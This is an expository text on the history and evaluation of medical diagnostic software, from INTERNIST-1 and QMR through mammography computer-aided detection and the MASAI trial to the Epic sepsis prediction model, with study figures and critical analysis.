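In the published profile of alcoholic hepatitis, jaundice has an evoking strength of 1, and a history of alcoholism and spider-shaped blood vessels on the skin each have a 2. If a hypothetical patient has all three, the disease scores 4 + 10 + 10 = 24. Loss of appetite has a frequency of 4, so the disease loses 15 points if the patient is eating normally. If he also has a swollen joint with an import of 3, which the disease does not explain, it loses another 10, for a total of −1.

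A disease with a total of −1 could still be accepted, because only the gap between diseases mattered. The program first identified the competitors of the highest-scoring disease. It treated two diseases as competitors if together they explained no more of the findings than one of them did alone. Otherwise the patient might have both. It accepted the leading disease once it was at least 90 points ahead of every competitor, slightly more than the 80 points given for a finding that proves a disease. If the gap was smaller, it asked questions to confirm the leading disease, rule out competitors or distinguish between the last few. After accepting a diagnosis, it set aside the findings that diagnosis explained and started again on the rest. This let it diagnose several diseases in one patient, which the Leeds program could not do.

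Like naive Bayes, the points system treated related findings as independent evidence. A patient with high levels of conjugated bilirubin in the blood usually has bilirubin in the urine as well, yet the program counted both findings in full.

### The test on 19 published cases

Miller and his co-authors tested the program on cases from Massachusetts General Hospital that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published in 1969. In these exercises, an expert reasons through a difficult case before learning what the pathologist found. The researchers reviewed 42 cases and kept the 19 whose major diagnoses were all in the knowledge base. Those 19 cases contained 43 major diagnoses.

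| | INTERNIST-1 | Treating clinicians | Expert discussants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and definite | 17 | 23 | 29 |
| Correct but tentative | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| Missed | 18 | 15 | 8 |
| Wrong diagnoses proposed | 11 | 13 | 13 |

The program found 25 of the 43 diagnoses (58%), compared with 28 for the clinicians and 35 for the discussants. This was impressive for such a simple scoring method, and the program proposed slightly fewer wrong diagnoses than either group of doctors. But leaving out 23 cases helped it a great deal. Miller and colleagues estimated that the knowledge base covered 70 to 75% of the major diagnoses in internal medicine. If the program had done equally well on the diagnoses it covered and missed the rest, it would have found only a little over 40%. A doctor with a new patient could not know in advance whether the program covered the disease.

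The program's most common error was to attribute a finding to the wrong disease and then ignore it for the rest of the case. It also could not represent the order of events, the severity of many findings or the relative positions of organs. In one patient with pancreatitis, it could not determine whether the liver or the pancreas was pressing on the stomach, and it diagnosed liver cancer. The researchers concluded that the program was not reliable enough for clinical use.

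### The end of the "Greek Oracle"

The group then changed its mind about what kind of help doctors needed. In *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems*, Miller and Masarie (1990) argued that the early developers' overambitious model of decision support had contributed to the poor acceptance of their programs. In that model, the doctor gives the program the facts of the case and waits for a diagnosis.

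INTERNIST-1 was impractical to use. Miller (2010) recalls in *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis* that one case usually took 60 to 90 minutes, because the user had to translate the patient's findings into the program's vocabulary, type them in and wait while the program processed them. More fundamentally, most doctors can still do part of the diagnosis when a case is difficult, so most of that time went into work they could have done themselves. A doctor who suspects lupus, for example, may only want to know which finding would best confirm it.

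Quick Medical Reference (QMR), which Miller and Masarie developed with Myers in the 1980s, used the same knowledge base on a personal computer but let the doctor decide what to ask. At the simplest level it was an electronic textbook that could list the findings of a disease or the diseases that resemble it. At the next level it combined a few findings to suggest diagnoses. Given a fever, a heart murmur, a slightly enlarged spleen and a low red cell count, QMR listed 135 possibilities in ranked order, with an infection of the heart valves first. Doctors could also enter their own diagnosis and see which findings supported it, which expected findings were missing and what to check next. A full consultation remained available as a third level. Most answers took seconds to a few minutes.

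QMR was also easier to keep up to date than MYCIN. Miller estimates that only 1 to 3% of the known findings of a typical disease change each year, whereas the best treatments can change within a few years. Even so, writing one disease profile took two to four weeks of full-time reading, and the whole knowledge base eventually took about 50 person-years.

Giving doctors control of the program meant that they had to know what it could do. When the developers gave out free copies at meetings of the American College of Physicians, they found that doctors expected functions QMR lacked and had not thought of some that it had. An hour's lecture and demonstration was not enough, and doctors needed to work on problems of their own with an experienced user beside them. A company later sold QMR, but sales faltered. Miller hypothesizes that poor training was the reason. The program is no longer on sale.

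### Four programs and 105 hard cases

By the early 1990s doctors could buy several such programs, but there was little independent evidence on any of them. *Performance of Four Computer-Based Diagnostic Systems* (Berner, Webster and colleagues, 1994) compared DXplain, Iliad, Meditel and QMR. Ten expert clinicians summarized 105 difficult cases based on real patients and listed the diagnoses they considered reasonable. The researchers entered each case into each program, using that program's vocabulary.

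The programs' lists included the correct diagnosis in 52 to 71% of cases, depending on the program. No program was best on every measure. On average, the experts judged only 19 to 37% of the suggestions relevant. The programs also left out more than half of the diagnoses the experts had listed.

On the other hand, each program suggested about two diagnoses per case that the experts had not thought of but later judged relevant. This is a better argument for the programs than their accuracy, because a doctor gains most from an idea she would not have had herself. Berner and colleagues concluded that the programs suited physicians who could pick out the relevant suggestions and ignore the rest. Their study tested the programs without users, so it could not show whether physicians could do this.

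### What happened when doctors used Iliad and QMR

*Enhancement of clinicians' diagnostic reasoning by computer-based consultation* (Friedman, Elstein and Wolf, 1999) tested the programs with people using them. The study is close to a direct test of the "fundamental theorem" that its lead author, Charles Friedman, proposed ten years later. The team recruited 216 people at three American universities that had played no part in developing the programs. A third were experienced internists on the faculty, a third were senior residents and a third were final-year medical students.

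Half the participants at each site used Iliad and half used QMR. Iliad covered 920 diseases and gave a probability for each diagnosis it listed. QMR covered 623 and ranked them using the 5-point scales from INTERNIST-1. After training, each participant worked through 9 of 36 difficult cases based on real patients. For each case, they wrote an ordered list of possible diagnoses without help, then consulted the program and wrote a new list.

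Participants listed the correct diagnosis in 39.5% of cases before the consultation and 45.4% afterwards, a gain of 5.9 percentage points. The table shows the changes behind that gain. It covers 1,935 consultations because the researchers lost one participant's data.

| | Correct diagnosis on the list afterwards | Not on the list afterwards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the list before | 647 | 117 | 764 |
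| Not on the list before | 232 | 939 | 1,171 |
| Total | 879 | 1,056 | 1,935 |

Participants gained the correct diagnosis in 232 consultations (12.0%) and dropped a correct diagnosis they already had in 117 (6.0%). Most consultations did not change whether participants had the correct diagnosis, and in nearly half, they lacked it both before and after.

The same figures suggest why such programs might help less in ordinary practice. Participants who started without the correct diagnosis found it 20% of the time (232 of 1,171), and those who started with it lost it 15% of the time (117 of 764). At these rates, the gains and losses would cancel out for users who were right in about 56% of cases without help, and more accurate users would do worse with the program. The rates would probably improve on easier cases, where doctors are surer of their diagnosis and programs are more often right,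 but doctors who are usually right would still have more correct diagnoses to lose.

Students gained more than residents and faculty. *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs*, a later randomised trial in general practice, cites the results for the 144 qualified physicians alone, whose score rose from 46.4% to 50.8%. By subtraction, the students' score must have risen from roughly 26% to 35%, about twice the physicians' gain. The difference makes sense if the programs mainly supplied knowledge that experienced doctors already had. Friedman and colleagues suggested that the programs might be useful for teaching, much as de Dombal's group had found with its teaching packages in Yorkshire and London.

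QMR helped more than Iliad, even though it covered about 300 fewer diseases. The researchers scored the quality of each list, and scores improved by 0.45 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores vary) with QMR and by 0.20 with Iliad. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

The study had no group that took a second look at each case without a program. Some participants might have improved their lists just by thinking again, so the programs' contribution could be smaller than 5.9 points. A textbook might also have helped as much, but nobody tested that. Participants also had training and used the program on every case, which made the setting more favourable. *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs* reports a 6% improvement from the much simpler method of showing GPs some possible diagnoses early in the consultation with a simulated patient.

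*Diagnostic omission errors in acute paediatric practice* (2006) notes that computer aids had still not been shown to improve diagnosis much in practice, mainly because consulting them took so long, a complaint MYCIN's builders would have recognized.

### DXplain and language models on the same 36 cases

DXplain outlasted most of its rivals. Researchers at Massachusetts General Hospital first developed it in 1984, and it now contains more than 2,680 disease profiles. *Dedicated AI Expert System vs Generative AI With Large Language Model* (Feldman, Hoffer and colleagues, 2025) compared DXplain with ChatGPT (running GPT-4) and Google's Gemini 1.5 on the 36 cases from Friedman's study. The cases had apparently never been published, so the language models were unlikely to have been trained on them.

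The researchers gave the language models each case as ordinary text and asked for at least 25 diagnoses in order of likelihood. DXplain needed far more human work, because three physicians marked the findings in each case and two members of the research team translated them into the program's vocabulary. The researchers then checked whether the correct diagnosis was among the first 25.

| | DXplain | ChatGPT | Gemini |
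|---|---|---|---|
| In the first 25, with laboratory results | 72% | 64% | 58% |
| In the first 25, without laboratory results | 56% | 42% | 39% |
| In the first 5, with laboratory results | 39% | 36% | 22% |

(The DXplain figures are for the version that received all the findings.)

None of the differences between DXplain and the language models was statistically significant, so the title of Mass General Brigham's press release, *Traditional Diagnostic Decision Support Systems Outperform Generative AI for Diagnosing Disease*, overstates the results. DXplain's own developers ran the comparison, and the system's knowledge base happened to include all 36 diagnoses. Liu and colleagues' findings on abdominal pain tools suggest that both facts would tend to favour DXplain.

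Including the correct diagnosis in a list of 25 is an easy test, and a doctor might not read the whole list. The figures for the first five diagnoses are closer to the task in Friedman's 1999 study, where participants could list up to six. Without help, the qualified physicians listed the correct diagnosis in 46.4% of these cases, a higher rate than that of any of the three systems in its first five. The comparison is rough because the list lengths differ slightly.

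How well GPT-4 did is also uncertain. Feldman and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Rutledge in which the same model, on the same 36 cases, listed the correct diagnosis among its first six 61% of the time. They describe this as consistent with their own result of 64%, but they counted the first 25 diagnoses. Their result for the first five was 36%, and a sixth diagnosis is very unlikely to explain the gap. The wording of the request or the scoring of near matches probably affected the results, so small differences between systems on these cases mean little.

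The systems missed different cases. Across all the versions of the test, DXplain failed to list the correct diagnosis in nine cases, and at least one language model listed it in six of those. Someone who always recognised the right suggestion would therefore have found 33 of the 36 diagnoses by consulting all three systems. Friedman's results give reason to doubt that real users would do nearly as well.

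The comparison is already out of date as a guide to language models, because the researchers ran both language models in March 2024 and much more capable ones have since replaced them. The comparison also involved no users. Feldman and colleagues regard accuracy as a prerequisite for a future study of clinicians working with a language model. Other researchers have run trials of physicians using GPT-4.

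## Computer detection in breast cancer screening

A doctor using an expert system had to examine the patient and describe the findings in the program's vocabulary. Software for mammograms (breast X-rays) works directly from the image. It also became much more widely used. By 2008, US radiologists used it for 74% of the screening mammograms of women on Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans.

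A screening programme invites women without symptoms, about 5 in 1,000 of whom have breast cancer. Radiologists recall women with suspicious mammograms for more tests, which may include a biopsy (removing a tissue sample). Most recalled women do not have cancer. Radiologists also miss some cancers, especially small ones and those hidden by dense tissue. Many European programmes use *double reading*, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, but in the United States usually only one does.

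### Marks for the radiologist to judge

The first generation of the software, called *computer-aided detection*, searched mammograms for clusters of tiny calcium deposits and for dense patches that might be tumours, and marked each suspicious spot. The radiologist read the mammogram first, then checked the marks for anything she had overlooked. If she found something, she recalled the woman.

Radiologists had to dismiss a great many false marks. Suppose a radiologist reads the mammograms of 1,000 women, 5 of whom have cancer, and would find 4 of the cancers on her own. The software makes 2,800 marks, or 2.8 per woman, the average in *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD) of interval cancers at prior negative screening mammograms* (2003). If it marks all 5 cancers, once on each of the two standard views of the breast, 10 marks are correct and 2,790 are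 false. The radiologist must dismiss 558 false marks for each cancer present, and all 2,790 to find the one cancer she would have missed. If she wrongly acts on 1 in 100 false marks, each in a different woman, she recalls about 28 healthy women to find that cancer.

The 2003 study also shows why such software looked better in tests than in clinics. Nineteen radiologists read 120 cases, including 31 women whose cancers were found only after a normal screening result. With the software, the radiologists identified cancer in 42.1% of readings where it was present, up from 32.2%, but false recalls also rose, from 16.9% to 23.9%. Over a quarter of the women in the test had cancer, so the radiologists made only about two additional false recalls for each additional cancer they identified. The same changes in a screening programme, where about 1 woman in 200 has cancer, would lead to roughly 140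 additional false recalls for each additional cancer.

### Approval and payment

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the ImageChecker M1000 in June 1998, six months after receiving the application. Oncology NEWS International's *FDA Approves ImageChecker Computer System* reported that in studies the device had raised the number of cancers radiologists detected from about 80 to almost 88 out of 100. The early studies mostly measured whether the software could mark cancers on selected mammograms, which is close to measuring its standalone accuracy. A mark on a missed cancer helps only if the radiologist picks it out from thousands of false marks.

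Congress required Medicare to cover the software before anyone had good evidence from ordinary clinics that it helped. In 2002, Medicare increased its payments. Radiologists had used the software for less than 5% of US screening mammograms in 2001, so most of its spread followed the increase. By 2015, Medicare was paying clinics about $7 per mammogram and many private insurers were paying more than $20, whether or not the software helped find cancer. These payments totaled over $400 million a year.

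### Results in American clinics

Joshua Fenton and colleagues published the first large study of ordinary practice in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2007. They followed 222,135 women who had 429,345 mammograms at 43 facilities in three states between 1998 and 2002. Seven of the facilities adopted ImageChecker during that time, which allowed a before-and-after comparison.

Constance Lehman and colleagues published a larger study in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2015, covering 323,973 women and 625,625 mammograms from 2003 to 2009. By then the mammograms were digital and radiologists had more experience with the software. The study compared mammograms read with and without the software, adjusting for differences such as the women's age.

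| | Fenton: before | Fenton: after | Lehman: without | Lehman: with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | 84,900 | 31,186 | 129,807 | 495,818 |
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% | 87.3% | 85.3% |
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% | 91.4% | 91.6% |
| Recalled for more tests | 10.1% | 13.2% | 9.1% | 8.7% |
| Biopsies per 1,000 mammograms | 14.7 | 17.6 | not reported | not reported |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 | 4.10 | 4.06 |

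In Fenton's study, recalls rose by almost a third and biopsies by a fifth, but the number of cancers found hardly changed. The rise in sensitivity could easily be due to chance, because only 156 women screened with the software had cancer. Fenton and colleagues estimated that the software led to about 157 recalls and 15 biopsies for each additional cancer it helped find.

Even that cancer might have been *ductal carcinoma in situ*, abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts, which often grow slowly and may never spread. After the facilities adopted the software, the condition's share of the cancers they found rose from 28% to 37%. The increase makes sense because the software was good at marking calcium deposits, a common sign of the condition.

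Fenton and colleagues concluded that the software made radiologists less accurate overall. Their model put the area under the curve at 0.871 with the software and 0.919 without it. But under a standard statistical model of the trade-off between sensitivity and specificity, the seven facilities' figures imply an area of about 0.93 both before and after they began using the software. Radiologists there may therefore have distinguished cancers from harmless spots as well as before, but recalled women more readily.

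The increase in recalls was also much smaller in a follow-up of 1.6 million mammograms, which NEJM Clinician summarised. At facilities that adopted the software, the recall rate rose only from 8.4% to 8.9%, and sensitivity did not change. In Lehman's study, the recall rate was slightly lower with the software. Radiologists may have learned to dismiss nearly all the software's marks, which would have prevented false alarms but also removed most of the possible benefit.

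In Lehman's most worrying result, 107 radiologists who read some mammograms with the software and some without it had a sensitivity of 83.3% with it and 89.6% without. A radiologist who first reads the mammogram carefully, and uses the marks only to add findings, cannot miss more cancers because of the software. If the drop was real, some radiologists must have searched less carefully or taken the absence of a mark as reassurance, which is automation bias. An earlier reader study supports this explanation, since radiologists in it were less likely to report a visible tumour without calcium deposits if the software had not marked it. But the 107 radiologists used the software for most of their mammograms, so their sensitivity without it is based on far fewer cancers, and Lehman and colleagues advised caution.

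Neither study was randomised, and clinics may have used the software more for difficult cases. AuntMinnie's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity*, however, reported in 2008 that a group led by the radiologist Matthew Gromet had found higher sensitivity for a single reader using the software, with only a small rise in recalls. Still, two large studies across many facilities found no increase in the number of cancers detected. In a commentary on Lehman's results, adapted in The Hospitalist's *Rescind Medicare coverage of CAD*, Fenton called for Medicare to stop paying for the software.

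The old software did better in England, where it was tested as a replacement for a second radiologist. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) reported a randomised trial of 31,057 women that compared one radiologist using the software with two radiologists working without it. For most of the women, the researchers used both methods on the same mammograms. One radiologist with the software found 198 of 227 cancers, and two radiologists found 199. The recall rate was 3.9% with the software and 3.4% with double reading, or 5 more recalls per 1,000 women. A health service short of radiologists might accept the extra recalls to halve the number of readings.

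### The MASAI trial

The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested newer software that also reduced the number of readings. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. The commercial AI system, Transpara, gave each mammogram a risk score. One radiologist read those with low or intermediate scores, about 90% of the total, and two read those with high scores. The AI also marked suspicious spots for the radiologists, as the older software had.

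*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the screening results. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next screening, or within two years. The false recalls in the table are total recalls minus cancers found.

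| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False recalls | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AI-supported screening found 29% more cancers per 1,000 women with 44% fewer readings. It found 76 more cancers with 83 more recalls, or about one extra recall for each additional cancer. Fenton's estimate for the older software was 157. Most of the additional cancers were invasive (able to spread), and these were mainly small tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes. The workload figure counts readings rather than hours, so it does not show exactly how much time the radiologists saved.

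The trial mainly tested whether interval cancers would become more common when only one radiologist read most women's mammograms. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The researchers had decided in advance to call AI-supported screening *non-inferior* (not unacceptably worse) if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%. The 95% confidence interval ran from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, so the result narrowly met this standard.

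The trial did not establish that AI prevents interval cancers. Lund University's announcement of the results, *AI support in breast cancer screening*, has "Fewer missed cancer cases" in its title. The AI group had 11 fewer interval cancers, but the p-value was 0.41, so a difference this large could easily arise by chance. If the true rates were 1.76 and 1.55, a trial would need nearly 600,000 women in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The AI group also had fewer large interval cancers (38 against 48), but the researchers reported this comparison only descriptively.

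It is less clear whether finding the additional cancers helped the women who had them. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers, so the AI group had 65 more cancers altogether (420 against 355). Randomisation should have given the groups similar numbers of women with cancer, and chance alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Many of the 65 are probably cancers that AI helped find early and standard screening would have found in a later round. Others may be *overdiagnosis*, the detection of cancers that would never have caused trouble, which leads to treatment the women don't need.

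The higher sensitivity does not settle this, because every overdiagnosed cancer counts as a correct detection. Finding 338 cancers instead of 262 would have raised sensitivity from 73.8% to 78.4% even if AI-supported screening had prevented no interval cancers. Later screening rounds could help answer the question, since earlier detection should leave fewer cancers to find in the AI group. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, Sánchez (2026) points out that MASAI did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer. The trial therefore gives strong evidence that AI-supported screening finds more cancers with less work, but not yet that it helps women live longer.

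### What changed from the first generation

The newer software is more accurate, mainly because it is more selective. Transpara uses a neural network, a program that learns from many example images which patterns indicate cancer. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* cites studies in which Transpara correctly classified most cancers found at screening and about half of interval cancers. The older software in the 2003 test also marked about half of the interval cancers (16 of 31), but it put marks on 82% of the mammograms from women without cancer. The studies used different women and scoring methods, so this comparison is only rough. But because the older software marked most healthy women's mammograms, it could not be used to choose which mammograms need a second radiologist.

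The AI's role in the workflow mattered at least as much. The older software gave the single radiologist in American clinics more to look at, while the AI in MASAI removed one of the two readings for most women and kept both for those more likely to have cancer. Suppose 6 women in 1,000 have cancer, and 5 of them are among the 100 with the highest scores. A second radiologist who reads only those 100 mammograms sees a cancer in 1 of every 20, instead of 1 in every 167. She also has good reason to take each one seriously, unlike a radiologist facing 2,790 false marks or a nurse facing constant sepsis alerts.

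MASAI cannot show how much of the gain came from the sorting and how much from the marks, because every woman in the AI group had both. A factorial design like the one Adams and colleagues used for abdominal pain could have separated the two effects. The English trial suggests that how the software is used matters even when the software itself is no better, since the older program did well when it replaced a second radiologist.

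The evidence is also much stronger. In Fenton's and Lehman's studies, differences between the clinics or women compared could have affected the results. The English trial was randomised, but it mainly compared two ways of reading the same mammograms. MASAI randomised women to one of two complete ways of running a screening programme and followed them for two years, long enough to count the cancers that screening had missed.

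Its comparison group had double reading, however, so the results do not apply directly to the United States, where one radiologist usually works alone. AI-STREAM, a cohort study in South Korea's screening programme, is closer to US practice because only one radiologist normally reads each mammogram there. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a 2026 review, reports that radiologists in the study found 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.01 without it, and that recalls did not change significantly. This suggests that newer software can also help a single radiologist, though AI-STREAM was not randomised.

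### Other screening studies

Results from other European programmes are mostly similar. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* gives figures for Germany and Denmark. In PRAIM, a German study of 463,094 women, radiologists using AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women. In Denmark, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 after AI was introduced, while false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63%. Neither study was randomised, so differences between the women or the periods may account for part of the gain.

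The Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study replaced one of two radiologists with AI and found 4% more cancers, a much smaller gain than in MASAI. Using AI alone for the initial reading found about as many cancers as two radiologists did. The 2026 review combined MASAI, AI-STREAM and ScreenTrustCAD and calculated an average increase in detection of 13%, but advises against using that number because the studies asked different questions. MASAI tested AI for sorting, ScreenTrustCAD tested it as a replacement for a radiologist, and the Korean study, AI-STREAM, tested it as an aid.

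*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening in multiple workflow settings* (2026) also stresses that the benefit depends on the AI tool and how a programme uses it. This Scottish study, known as GEMINI, tested several workflows. Times Higher Education reported the main result under the title *Pioneering study finds AI increases cancer detection by more than 10 percent*. In England, researchers tested Google's AI on scans from 175,000 women. Dara O'Hare of Imperial College London reports that it detected more cancers than human readers, with fewer false positives.

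Many Swedish regions have begun to introduce AI-supported screening, according to Lund University. Britain is first running a larger trial, called EDITH (Early Detection using Information Technology in Health). It started in November 2026 with a budget of £10 million and will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world's largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026) confirms that recruitment has begun.

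EDITH is a cluster-randomised trial. According to its entry in the ISRCTN register of clinical trials, it randomises clinic days, so all women who attend a clinic on the same day have their mammograms read in the same way. The researchers will also compare the cost to the health service of replacing the second radiologist with AI, or of using AI for sorting, with the cost of keeping two radiologists.

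## Sepsis alerts in hospital record systems

Sepsis alert software runs inside a hospital's electronic record system and automatically recalculates each patient's risk several times an hour. Unlike the marks that software puts on a mammogram, which radiologists look at while reading the image, a sepsis alert interrupts a nurse or doctor who is busy with something else.

*Sepsis* is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to infection damages its own organs. About one in three patients who die in American hospitals have it, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The main treatments are antibiotics and intravenous fluids, which seem to work best when given early. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, cite research in which each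 hour of delay was associated with a 4% increase in mortality. But signs of sepsis such as fever, a fast pulse and confusion have many other causes, and no single test confirms it. Researchers usually identify cases afterwards by applying a set of rules to the patient's record, and these rules vary between researchers.

### From a risk score to an interruption

The best-studied alert comes from Epic Systems, whose record software more than half of US hospitals use. The first version of the Epic Sepsis Model, released in 2018, used *logistic regression*, a standard formula for turning a list of facts into a probability:

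risk = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …))

Each x is a fact from the record, such as a temperature or laboratory result, and each b is the weight the model gives it. Epic built the model on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The model produces a score from 0 to 100. Each hospital chooses a threshold, and the system sends an alert when a patient's score reaches it. Epic suggested between 5 and 8, and the University of Michigan's hospital, Michigan Medicine, chose 6.

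A model that scores patients every 15 minutes produces 96 scores per patient per day. During a long stay, a patient without sepsis is scored hundreds of times, and any one score that crosses the threshold causes a false alarm.

### The Epic model at Michigan Medicine

Hundreds of hospitals were using the model before outsiders had properly tested it. In 2021, a Michigan team that included Andrew Wong and Karandeep Singh published a test of it in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. The test covered 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients between December 2018 and October 2019. The table shows the results at a threshold of 6, with the cells the study didn't report calculated by subtraction from its published totals.

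| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model flagged 18% of all hospital stays but only 33% of those with sepsis. Its positive predictive value was 12%, so staff would have had to evaluate about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis, even if they responded only to each patient's first alert. The area under the curve was 0.63, not far above the 0.5 expected by chance.

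Most of the 843 patients the system caught were already getting proper care, and only 183 had not received antibiotics in time. An alert might have helped those 183, but the hospital would have had to respond to 38 flagged stays to reach each one. The figure of 183 is also an upper limit, since a doctor who sees an alert may still decide to wait.

Epic had reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83. The two groups had measured different things, and Singh did not accuse the company of a mistake in its analysis. Epic counted patients as having sepsis if the hospital had billed for it, and billing habits vary between departments and hospitals. It also set the start of sepsis at the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Singh said Epic had developed the model to predict sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. The Michigan team used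 criteria closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Dataset shift, which had affected the Leeds program in Copenhagen, may also have contributed to the difference, because Epic's data came from three other health organisations.

### Telling clinicians what they already know

The first version used antibiotic orders as one of its predictors. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a patient's risk is 3% and that an antibiotic order triples the odds. The risk rises to about 8.5%, above an alert threshold of 6%. The alert then goes to the doctor who has just ordered the antibiotics because she suspects sepsis. A standalone test counts this correct alert as a success, even though the doctor learned nothing from it.

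Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much of the model's accuracy came from such cases. They scored the same model three times on 77,582 stays at Michigan Medicine, 4.9% of which involved sepsis, using less of the record each time. They treated orders for antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures or a lactate test (a blood test that helps show how severe sepsis is) as signs that clinicians had recognised the problem.

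| Scores included | Area under the curve | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only scores before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only scores before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, a flagged patient was about as likely to have sepsis as a patient picked at random. The university's announcement described the 2021 study as removing alerts that came after a clinician had intervened. But in the second row, Kamran and colleagues got almost the same figure by removing only the scores that came after patients met the sepsis criteria. In 85% of sepsis cases, the first sign of treatment came before patients met those criteria. The 0.63 reported in 2021 therefore probably overstated how much new information the model provided.

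Prediction is also harder early in a stay, when the record contains less. To allow for this, the researchers built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores and background facts but no clinicians' orders. Its area under the curve also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, while the Epic model's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. So perhaps more than half of the Epic model's fall reflects the difficulty of the task, and the rest reflects the model's dependence on what clinicians were doing. A blood culture order is also an imperfect sign that a doctor has recognized sepsis, because a doctor may order one to rule sepsis out and still benefit from a warning.

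Sepsis systems can avoid redundant alerts by skipping obvious cases. At a San Diego health system, a high score sends an advisory to the nurse, but the designers chose not to target patients who arrive with a fever, a racing heart and low blood pressure. Wardi, a doctor there, told Dorothy Brooks that an alert adds little benefit once the team has a clear case. This choice would lower the model's sensitivity in a standalone test but make its alerts more useful.

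Staff who get too many useless alerts stop responding to them. The 2026 commentary *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023.

### Other hospitals and a new version

The first version did better in some hospitals than in others. Researchers studied more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals to find out why (University of Michigan, *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*). They suggested that such models may be most useful where patients are less severely ill, because sepsis is easier to distinguish from other conditions there. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) tested the model in two county emergency departments, where it again performed poorly (*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*).

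Epic released a second version in 2022. It replaced the single formula with a large set of decision trees and adopted Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition that requires a suspected infection together with new organ damage. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* quotes the company as saying that this definition did not exist when it developed the first version. Epic also began recommending that hospitals train the model on their own patients' data before using it, according to STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*.

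The new version is clearly better. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) ran both versions on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. Across the health systems, the area under the curve was 0.82 to 0.92 for the new version and 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. When they used only scores from before clinicians showed signs of recognising sepsis, the new version still reached 0.80 to 0.90. Its correct alerts typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours ahead of the clinicians. More than 100 organisations were still using the old version in August 2025.

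The range of 0.82 to 0.92 in the four-system study is higher than the 0.63 of 2021 partly because the study included people who visited the emergency department and went home, and a model can easily give most of them a low score. Dutta and colleagues ran the new version silently on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham in Boston, where 68% of the patients went home from the emergency department. Under the Sepsis-3 definition, the area under the curve was 0.89 for all patients but only 0.75 for those admitted from the emergency department.

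The definition of sepsis also affected the results. For the same patients and scores, the area under the curve was 0.94 by Medicare's quality-reporting definition, 0.89 by Sepsis-3 and 0.85 by the definition used for public health surveillance. The share of encounters counted as sepsis ranged from 1.2% to 2.9%. A hospital that sees only one of these figures cannot tell how well the model would find the patients its doctors would want to treat.

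When Sepsis-3 is the reference standard, a patient whose infection everybody missed counts as not having sepsis, because the definition recognises an infection only if somebody ordered cultures and gave antibiotics. Sepsis-3 may also set the time of onset too late. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times* reports a survey in which 153 clinicians read vignettes based on eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset, so an alert four hours before onset would come three hours after they wanted to begin.

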